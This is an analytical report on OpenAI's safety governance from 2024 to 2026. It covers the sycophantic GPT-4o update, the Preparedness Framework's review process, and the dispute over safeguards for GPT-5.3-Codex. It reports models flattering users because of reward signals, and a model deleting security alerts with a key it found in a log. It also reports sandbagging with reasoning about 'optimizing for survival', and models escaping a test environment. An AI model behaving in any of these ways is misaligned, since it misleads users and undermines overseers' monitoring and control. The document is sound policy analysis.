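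OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after GPT-4o launched. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee had 90 days to produce recommendations, and Altman was one of its four original members. The committee later gained the power to delay a release, which could help a tester who needs another week, but only if the tester's doubts reach the committee before the launch.

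### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then almost a year old, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the explanation OpenAI published on 29 April.

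On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank for a company document. It explains how training made the model more flattering. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The company thinks that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

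OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch:

| Check | What it covers | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff spend time with the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy |
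| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy |
| Frontier-risk checks | Severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | These look for other dangers |
| User trials (A/B tests) | A small number of users try the new version, and staff compare ratings and usage | The users seemed to like it |

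OpenAI therefore had good numbers, but a few experts had a vague feeling that something was wrong. It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote only that "we decided" and did not name the person or group who approved the launch.

The user trial was particularly poorly suited to detecting this flaw. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a good result was almost guaranteed. A small trial can also miss rare harms. Suppose 100,000 people tried the update and it seriously harmed one in 10,000. Those ten people would hardly affect the average rating, especially if some of them liked what the model told them. At the same rate, the update would seriously harm 50,000 people among 500 million users.

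It is hard to say how much harm the update did. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) discussed the episode after the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about people whose conversations with chatbots sent them "spiraling". The faulty version was in use for only about four days, so it can't explain much of a problem that lasted longer.

### Why a preparedness review would have missed it

More time with the Preparedness team would almost certainly not have helped. OpenAI runs its frontier-risk checks on models that might be at the frontier, and a new personality for a year-old model may not have qualified. If it had, the testers would have measured the model's maximum capabilities, which flattery barely changes. If GPT-4o could not already help a novice make a pathogen, becoming more agreeable would not have given it that ability. A very agreeable model might be easier to talk out of a refusal, and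 a review of the safeguards could detect that, but this would be a side effect of the real problem, the flattery itself.

The testers' methods also direct attention away from sycophancy. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, which leaves out part of the default behaviour that ordinary users get. Many of their threat models begin with somebody who wants to cause harm, while the person at risk from a sycophantic chatbot may just be angry or about to make a bad decision. The harm also builds up over many conversations, which probably puts it outside the framework.

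Persuasion was the one category that might have come close to covering sycophancy, and OpenAI dropped it from the framework in the same month as the update. Keeping it would probably have made little difference, because being good at changing people's minds is quite different from telling them they are already right.

Having the SAG review every update would have added five cases in GPT-4o's first year, because OpenAI made five major changes to the model's personality and helpfulness in that time. The group would have had less time for weapons and cyberattacks. The people who spotted the problem in April were also already on the staff, and they needed a rule that gave their doubts some weight.

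OpenAI promised that its safety review would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or expert impressions, even when user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The new rules belong to the ordinary launch review, where product safety staff work, not to the Preparedness Framework.

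The new rules would have changed the April decision only if someone had been willing to use them. The testers had complained about tone and style, which a manager could have treated as a matter of taste just as easily as under the old rules. OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's impression must be to stop a launch, or who makes that judgement.

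## OpenAI's 2025 rules: how a model passes through the Safety Advisory Group

On 15 April 2025, nine days before the update that made GPT-4o flattering, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It was the first revision since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI was still applying these rules in September 2026, when it rated its model Astra as Critical.

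OpenAI gave several reasons for the revision. Its models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, so the main job had been to measure them. It expected its next models to need reliable safeguards, which take planning across the whole company to build. It was also releasing models more often, because it had found ways to improve them with less new training. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

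Suppose OpenAI has trained a model, here called Heron, and wants to add it to ChatGPT next month. Heron can search the web, run code and interpret photographs of laboratory results.

### Which deployments the rules cover

Staff first have to settle whether Heron falls under the rules at all. OpenAI applies them whenever a new release, or a change to an old one, might plausibly bring a model to High or Critical, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. It gives four examples:

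- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that is substantially more capable than earlier ones, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further) or download it
- a small update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

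Heron clearly qualifies because it is a frontier model. The last example is harder to apply, because someone has to notice the unexpected ability before the rules require the tests that would reveal it. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model it fine-tunes or distils from one below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained more broadly that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that week without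 a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

### The Capabilities Report

OpenAI next runs Heron through automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff choose this score in advance, which makes an inconvenient result harder to explain away.

The framework contains no scores, so the figures below are made up, though the first two thresholds match scores by human experts that OpenAI published in 2025.

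| Test | Indicative threshold | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing laboratory procedures that went wrong | 42%, the median for doctoral scientists | 46% |
| Practical biology know-how that is hard to find in print | 80%, the experts' consensus answers | 74% |
| Breaking into a simulated company network without hints | 1 success in 30 attempts | 0 |
| Reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own engineers | 60% | 41% |

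Staff compile these results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with any caveats about interpreting the results. For Heron, they warn that the model could search the web during the laboratory test and may have looked up some of the answers.

The SAG then has three main options:

1. It can determine that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend the matching safeguards.
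2. It can determine that the model has not crossed one, and recommend no further action. OpenAI allows this if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds.
3. It can ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

The group closes the cases on cybersecurity and self-improvement. Biology is harder to decide because one score is above its threshold and the other is below, so the group asks for a deep dive. Seven biologists spend a day with a version of Heron that almost never refuses. They find that it plans very well but still makes mistakes that would set a beginner back by weeks. An outside laboratory repeats the first test without web access, and Heron scores 43 percent.

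The SAG has to decide without proof. OpenAI asks it for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high score doesn't oblige the group to rate a model High. The group can, however, stop looking if the scores are low. That is a reasonable way to save experts' time if the automated tests are good, but if they miss a capability, the SAG may never order the deep dive that would have found it.

The process also relies on the model doing its best on tests. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, among its new research categories, which are abilities it wants to study but cannot yet track the way it tracks biological ones. If staff find that a model sandbags, they have to overcome this with better testing or assume a cautious upper estimate of its abilities.

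In Heron's case the SAG decides on High.

### The Safeguards Report

OpenAI wants the second report, on protection, to set out the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk, and any important limits of the evidence. Staff are supposed to start on the safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, so Heron's team began months ago.

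For misuse, staff can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI has separate arguments for a misaligned model, which might cause harm by itself. People later disagreed about when the rules require those arguments.

Suppose Heron answers safely 90 percent of the time when experts attack it, and an automated monitor catches 80 percent of the unsafe answers. If the two fail independently, 2 percent of attacks succeed. An attacker who makes 200 attempts would get about four useful answers but would also set off the monitor about 16 times, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast OpenAI bans the account. The number of useful answers would probably be higher than four, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

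The SAG has three options here as well:

1. It can find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommend deployment.
2. It can ask for more tests of the safeguards.
3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of deployment.

The SAG asks for more tests to find out what happens after a ban. A tester whom OpenAI has banned opens a new account within an hour. The SAG therefore finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends that OpenAI release Heron without the ability to read laboratory photographs until the company can check users' identities.

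For a High model, each option leads towards some form of release. The SAG could presumably still write that no available safeguard is good enough. But OpenAI told the group in 2023 that a pause, though a last resort, was "potentially necessary", and the 2025 rules omit that phrase.

OpenAI also never defines "sufficiently". Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". He has a point, because even though OpenAI could hardly give a credible estimate of the chance of a pandemic, it could say, for example, how many days a team of experts must try and fail to break the safeguards before the SAG may call them sufficient.

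### Who decides on the release

The SAG sends leadership its recommendation on Heron, with reasons. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release the model. Under the rules, the chief executive could, for example, release Heron with the photograph feature switched on because it seems to be the main reason anyone would want the model. Leadership could also release Heron without consulting the SAG at all, because OpenAI kept the 2023 clause against a "filibuster" by the SAG.

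The board's Safety and Security Committee could look into the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI still sets no waiting period, so millions of people might have used Heron before the committee finds out about the disagreement over it.

Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, so they have some chance of noticing if leadership overruled it. They can also report violations of the framework, but overruling the SAG is not a violation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but not the SAG's advice.

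In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used a method from the study of designed objects to sort the framework's provisions by how strongly each pushes people towards an action, from allowing it to demanding it. They concluded that OpenAI requests tests for a small minority of the known kinds of AI risk and demands no tests, because the chief executive can bypass any of them.

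Their standard is very strict. They point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but almost any voluntary policy would fail on that ground. They also state that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the SSC, although he had left it a year earlier. They are right about the chief executive's powers, however, and that matters more than how they rank the rest of the text.

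### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025, three months after publishing the rules, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject on the web, operate a browser and run code. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that it was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in biology. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI admits that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, OpenAI's threshold for High.

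The test results were mixed:

- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the model did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median doctoral scientist, who scored 42 percent.
- On practical know-how it beat the 63 percent that marks the 80th percentile of doctoral experts, though it fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
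- Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that almost never refuses. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but it also gave wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, but the company believed these small improvements could add up to push a model over the threshold. This is a good argument, because staff who compare each model only with the one before it may never find one that seems to have crossed the threshold.

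The SAG recommended treating the launch as High. This recommendation does not quite match any of the SAG's listed options, because the group neither found that the model had crossed the threshold nor ruled it out. It chose the safer assumption instead of waiting for better evidence.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. On hard prompts from experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the trained model answered safely 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High. Two automated monitors backed up the model. The first identified 96 percent of conversations about biology, and the second detected 84 percent of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test.

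The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven "universal" attacks, which work on many different questions, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the model for 40 hours and got past some layers of protection but never all of them.

OpenAI also had people without a background in biology answer quizzes about making two known agents, abrin and anthrax. Those who used ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5 percent on abrin, against 44.7 percent for those who had only search engines and similar resources. On anthrax they did slightly worse, averaging 36.9 percent against 37.8 percent. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. The participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so the result is evidence about the safeguards but only weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

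The SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that somebody might still discover a new universal attack after release, but it expected this to be difficult. It also expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questions, so it thought it would have time to notice and respond.

*ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the system card, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the High security controls that the framework requires for such a model. It also notes that OpenAI said nothing about misalignment.

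The case is decent evidence that the SAG will recommend the stricter course when test results are unclear, but weaker evidence that it can make the company accept a setback, such as a delayed launch. OpenAI had been working on its biological safeguards for more than a year, so the High rating may not have delayed anything, and nothing in the system card suggests that leadership resisted the recommendation.

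OpenAI took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, one of the models in GPT-5, and treated it as High in biology. By 2026 the company said it does this when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

### What OpenAI removed in 2025

A comparison of OpenAI's 2023 text with OpenAI's 2025 text turns up several changes to who does what.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's stated reason |
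|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | A named party that runs tests, keeps the Scorecard and can ask for urgent review | Not named | None |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | A report to the SAG for each covered deployment | None for ending the monthly report |
| Choosing the SAG | Leadership appoints, in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints | None |
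| Papers for the board | Directors receive them without asking | The SSC has "visibility" and can demand reports | None |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | None |
| Safety drills | At least one a year recommended | "Deprioritized" | Continuous attacks on the safeguards are more durable |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked categories | Outside the framework | It does not fit the criteria, and many of the problems need wider solutions |

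The Preparedness team still existed in April 2025. OpenAI had named it in its paper for the Paris summit two months earlier, and may have left team names out of its rules because it often reorganises. But the team lost the rights it had in 2023 to demand an urgent review itself and to receive a copy of each case that the SAG's chair sent to leadership. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we can request a fast track", which gives no particular employee the right to insist on one.

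Losing the monthly report may matter more. The SAG receives a Capabilities Report when a launch is near and everyone is busy. The monthly report would have arrived whether or not a launch was coming, and it included forecasts. The SAG can still recommend long-term investments to leadership, but no one is required to send it regular updates from the testers.

The board's role has changed in the same direction. Directors no longer have a say in who joins the SAG, and the rules no longer require that they receive documents without having to ask. The old board had complained that the chief executive told it too little. The present committee can demand any report, but that helps only if it knows there is something to ask about.

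OpenAI's reason for giving up the drills is not very convincing. A drill shows whether staff know whom to call on a Sunday night and whether anyone is willing to switch off a profitable product, while attacking the safeguards shows whether an outsider can get past them. The company could have kept both, especially as one drill a year takes few resources.

OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion is better, though disputed. It argues that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not meet it. The company now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought this reasonable because persuasion is vaguer than risks such as chemical weapons, and hard to test before release.

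Others disagreed. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to some of the problem but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He put OpenAI's argument to the company's own model o3. The response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category.

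That would have been a sensible compromise. Usage rules are probably enough for a model that writes as persuasively as a newspaper columnist. They would help much less against a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which was the Critical level in 2023. According to Axios, OpenAI's recent models had already risen to medium on persuasion, one level below where the old rules would have required protections before release. Bogen said it would be a troubling trend if companies downgraded risks just as their models approached them.

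The 2023 rules allowed OpenAI to release a high-risk model once protections had brought its score down to medium. Goldman and Kahn therefore overstated the change when they wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider high-risk ones. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the score taken after protections with the SAG's judgement of the safeguards, which is harder for outsiders to check.

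### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI also added a clause on what it calls marginal risk, meaning the risk that its own model adds to a world in which other dangerous models already exist. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

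- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning behind it is that if anyone can get instructions for a pathogen from a rival's model, strict refusals by ChatGPT prevent few attacks but still annoy biologists with legitimate questions.

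Critics thought the rules encouraged AI companies to race each other. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competition drives its decisions.

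OpenAI anticipated the objection. It says the third condition is there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and repeats in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its safeguards would stay more protective than the rival's.

This answers only part of the objection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 98 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50 percent. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60 percent and still be more protective. The least careful developer would then set the minimum standard for everyone who adopts such a clause. The first condition is a better protection, because two weakly guarded models can be worse than one. For instance, the rival might fix its model the next month and leave OpenAI's as the easier target. The clause would not then require OpenAI to restore its safeguards. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

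The SAG could also reach the same result without anyone formally changing the requirements. When it reviews an ordinary Safeguards Report, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, so it could find weaker safeguards sufficient because a rival's are weak. OpenAI has to tell the public only about the formal change. A cautious SAG would not use this latitude, but it seems strange to leave it open when the formal route is so carefully written.

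### The Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

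OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also brings back a risk related to persuasion, now called "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. But OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory, gives no risk levels for it, and still thinks monitoring after release is the best response.

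The SAG keeps an advisory role. When OpenAI accepts the risk from a model, it must write down why, and the SAG's recommendations inform that justification. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold, a useful addition because it gives staff something specific to check after release. Outside experts may help the SAG judge whether a proposed deployment is safe. OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 rules for the rest of its decision-making, so leadership can still overrule the group.

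This document lists the Head of Preparedness, whose team the 2025 rules do not mention, among those who may propose changes to it. The SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may also propose changes. OpenAI's lawyers run the process and decide which updates the document needs. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation on them.

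The SSC, which OpenAI describes as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee material changes. OpenAI has to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update. The Irish company is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for following the EU code. Its directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes, which puts a second board above the SAG, at least on paper. OpenAI does not specify whether the Irish directors can stop a European release that leadership in San Francisco has approved.

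## GPT-5.3-Codex: the advisory group's judgement on a disputed rule, 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its 2025 framework required, and so of possibly breaking a new California law. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require those safeguards for this model and cited the SAG's judgement, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

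### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for instance by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, and this was the first model to pass the threshold on all of them:

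- On professional-level hacking puzzles, it did as well as the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 percent, against 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On attacks against simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80 percent, against 53 percent.

The SAG and leadership had reviewed earlier models' results and decided that those models fell short of High. This time OpenAI could not rule out High, so it took the same precaution it had taken with ChatGPT agent in biology.

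The SAG judged the safeguards against misuse sufficient, although testers had found six "universal" attacks on the main monitor and the UK AI Security Institute had built another in about ten hours. OpenAI relied on catching and banning attackers as well as blocking their requests. Fortune (2026) reported that it also delayed full access through its API, which lets customers automate a model at scale.

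The Midas Project was instead worried that a model might misbehave on its own while OpenAI's staff were using it. A coding model works inside the company's systems all day, and if it is also good at hacking, it might be able to get around the software that monitors it. GPT-5.3-Codex did something like this on a small scale in one of the network tests. After setting off too many security alerts, it found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and then finished the task. It had instructions to attack that network, so this is evidence of its ability but not much evidence of what it would do unprompted.

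### The wording in dispute

The argument turns on "long-range autonomy", one of the research categories in the 2025 framework. OpenAI defines it as carrying out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack, without a person directing the model. These are the relevant passages:

| Passage | Wording | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 framework, safeguards for High cybersecurity | Safeguards "against misalignment", at the High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment" | The critics |
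| 2025 framework, risk described in the same row | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that gets past sandboxes and monitors could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | OpenAI |
| 2025 framework, entry on long-range autonomy | For a model at High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Disputable |
| 2025 framework, arguments staff may make about a misaligned model | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Mostly the critics |
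| System card, February 2026 | The safeguards apply when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |

A building site might have a similar table. The risk column lists deaths from falling loads while the crane is running, and the rule column lists wearing a helmet. A worker who takes his helmet off when the crane stops may have understood the purpose of the rule, but he has still broken it.

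OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cybersecurity ability was enough by itself. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. thezvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and also thought the stricter policy was better. Stein-Perlman had already noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, that cybersecurity was the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

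The critics' reading fits the text better. The entry on long-range autonomy most naturally means that a model with that ability needs a misalignment report if it is also High in any category. That already covers a model that is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the separate requirement in the cybersecurity row adds very little. It is also hard to see why the biology row has no such requirement unless hacking is a special case.

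OpenAI's explanation of what it meant is still believable, because whoever wrote the row was clearly thinking about the two abilities together, and people often write a condition in one column and forget to repeat it in the next.

But the framework already allowed for OpenAI's argument, since "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims that staff can make in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI could have written a report on internal use, argued in it that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, and listed the weaknesses of its evidence for the SAG to assess. Instead it treated the lack of autonomy as a reason the safeguards were not needed.

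### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it still had no good test of long-range autonomy, which it had named as an ability to study ten months earlier. It said it had "had to lean on proxy evaluations" such as TerminalBench, which gives a model self-contained jobs to do on a computer by typing commands. thezvi reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on version 2.0, up from 64 percent for its predecessor and well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day.

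A high score on such jobs does not show that a model could run a hacking campaign for a week. But OpenAI also had no robust threshold for long-range autonomy, so no score would automatically have counted against the model, and someone had to decide what the results meant.

Other evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, against instructions, and the testers had to restart it. Irregular's results suggest that the model could not carry out a long attack alone.

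Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also provided some evidence about the model's inclinations. It found low rates of covert behaviour but a stronger ability to sabotage AI research than in any model it had tested before. It also found that the model sometimes did badly on purpose in tests of knowledge, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short and told the model to do harm, so they are weak evidence of whether it could keep up a secret effort for days.

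An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the proxy tests, and that "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group" confirmed this. The system card reports the SAG's finding on misuse but does not mention the group in its discussion of autonomy. Readers of the card could therefore learn that the tests were weak, but not that the SAG's opinion had helped make up for this weakness.

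The SAG may well have been right about the model, but OpenAI used inconsistent standards of proof. It could not rule out dangerous ability in either cybersecurity or autonomy, yet it assumed the model had the ability in cybersecurity and lacked it in autonomy. thezvi praised the cybersecurity decision and argued that the same logic should have applied to autonomy.

The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyberattacks at the High level, and long-range autonomy means being able to carry out something like such an attack without human direction. Doubt about whether the model can automate these attacks makes it difficult to be confident that it lacks long-range autonomy, though OpenAI could reply that long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

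### Should the SAG interpret the rules it oversees?

Under the 2025 rules, the SAG makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. The rules do not specify who decides what the framework requires of a model it clearly covers, such as this one. In the system card, OpenAI explains "our intended meaning" but does not name the person or group who settled on it, so the SAG may have chosen the narrower reading or only applied it. Under the narrower reading, the SAG's judgement about autonomy determined whether the safeguards were necessary.

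There are good reasons to let the SAG interpret the framework. It approves the threat models behind the rules, so its members probably know what a badly worded row was meant to do. No company can foresee every case, and formally amending each unclear phrase would take a lot of time. An outsider would also struggle to judge whether a model that can work for ten hours is dangerous.

The main problem is that the Safety Advisory Group interprets a disputed rule at launch, when it already knows which model each reading would delay and how much the delay would cost. OpenAI should settle what a rule means in advance, for the same reason it sets its test thresholds in advance. Leadership also appoints the group, which makes it harder for it to insist on a reading that would delay a launch.

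The stricter reading would probably have required OpenAI to build better safeguards or use its newest coding model much less, while competitors went on using theirs. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, checking the model's work afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way that a Safeguards Report on internal use would need.

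The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That seems right. The SAG could still interpret the rules, but a reading that loosens them should apply only from the next launch, unless the board's Safety and Security Committee agrees to use it sooner. That would give employees and outsiders some time to object. It would also delay a few harmless launches, but that is worth accepting to stop a company from reinterpreting its rules just before a launch.

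### SB 53 and the duty to follow a published framework

Before California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, this dispute would have been about a voluntary promise. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), "large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must also review its framework every year.

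SB 53 lets the company decide most of what its safety framework says. It forbids misleading statements about compliance, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. According to ZwillGen, the law also stops developers from silencing covered employees who have good reason to believe that their company has broken it. An employee who thinks the SAG has misread a rule can therefore take the matter outside the company.

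Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can write its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

thezvi thought OpenAI had broken the law but saw two weaknesses in it. A few million dollars would not be worth delaying the model by a day, and the law punishes a company for making a good promise and then admitting that it fell short. A company that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards would have had much less to fear.

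OpenAI's legal position changed in May 2026, when it made the Frontier Governance Framework its official framework under SB 53. The new framework's middle level for cyberattacks is close to the old definition of High, but for that level OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures rather than any specific safeguards against misalignment. It also calls its risk levels for loss of control exploratory, except those on self-improvement. A complaint like the Midas Project's would now be harder to bring under SB 53, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing the framework this way.

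### What has happened since

In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The issue returned in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly working without human direction for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that Johnston said OpenAI could hardly say these models lacked long-range autonomy, and asked "where are the safeguards now".

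The incident makes the stricter reading look wiser, because safeguards for internal use take time to build and that reading would have required OpenAI to start earlier. It does not prove that the SAG misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, since the July models were newer and more capable.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, paused access to the model, and built new tests from what they had learned. In August, six months after promising clearer wording, OpenAI was still preparing the next version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

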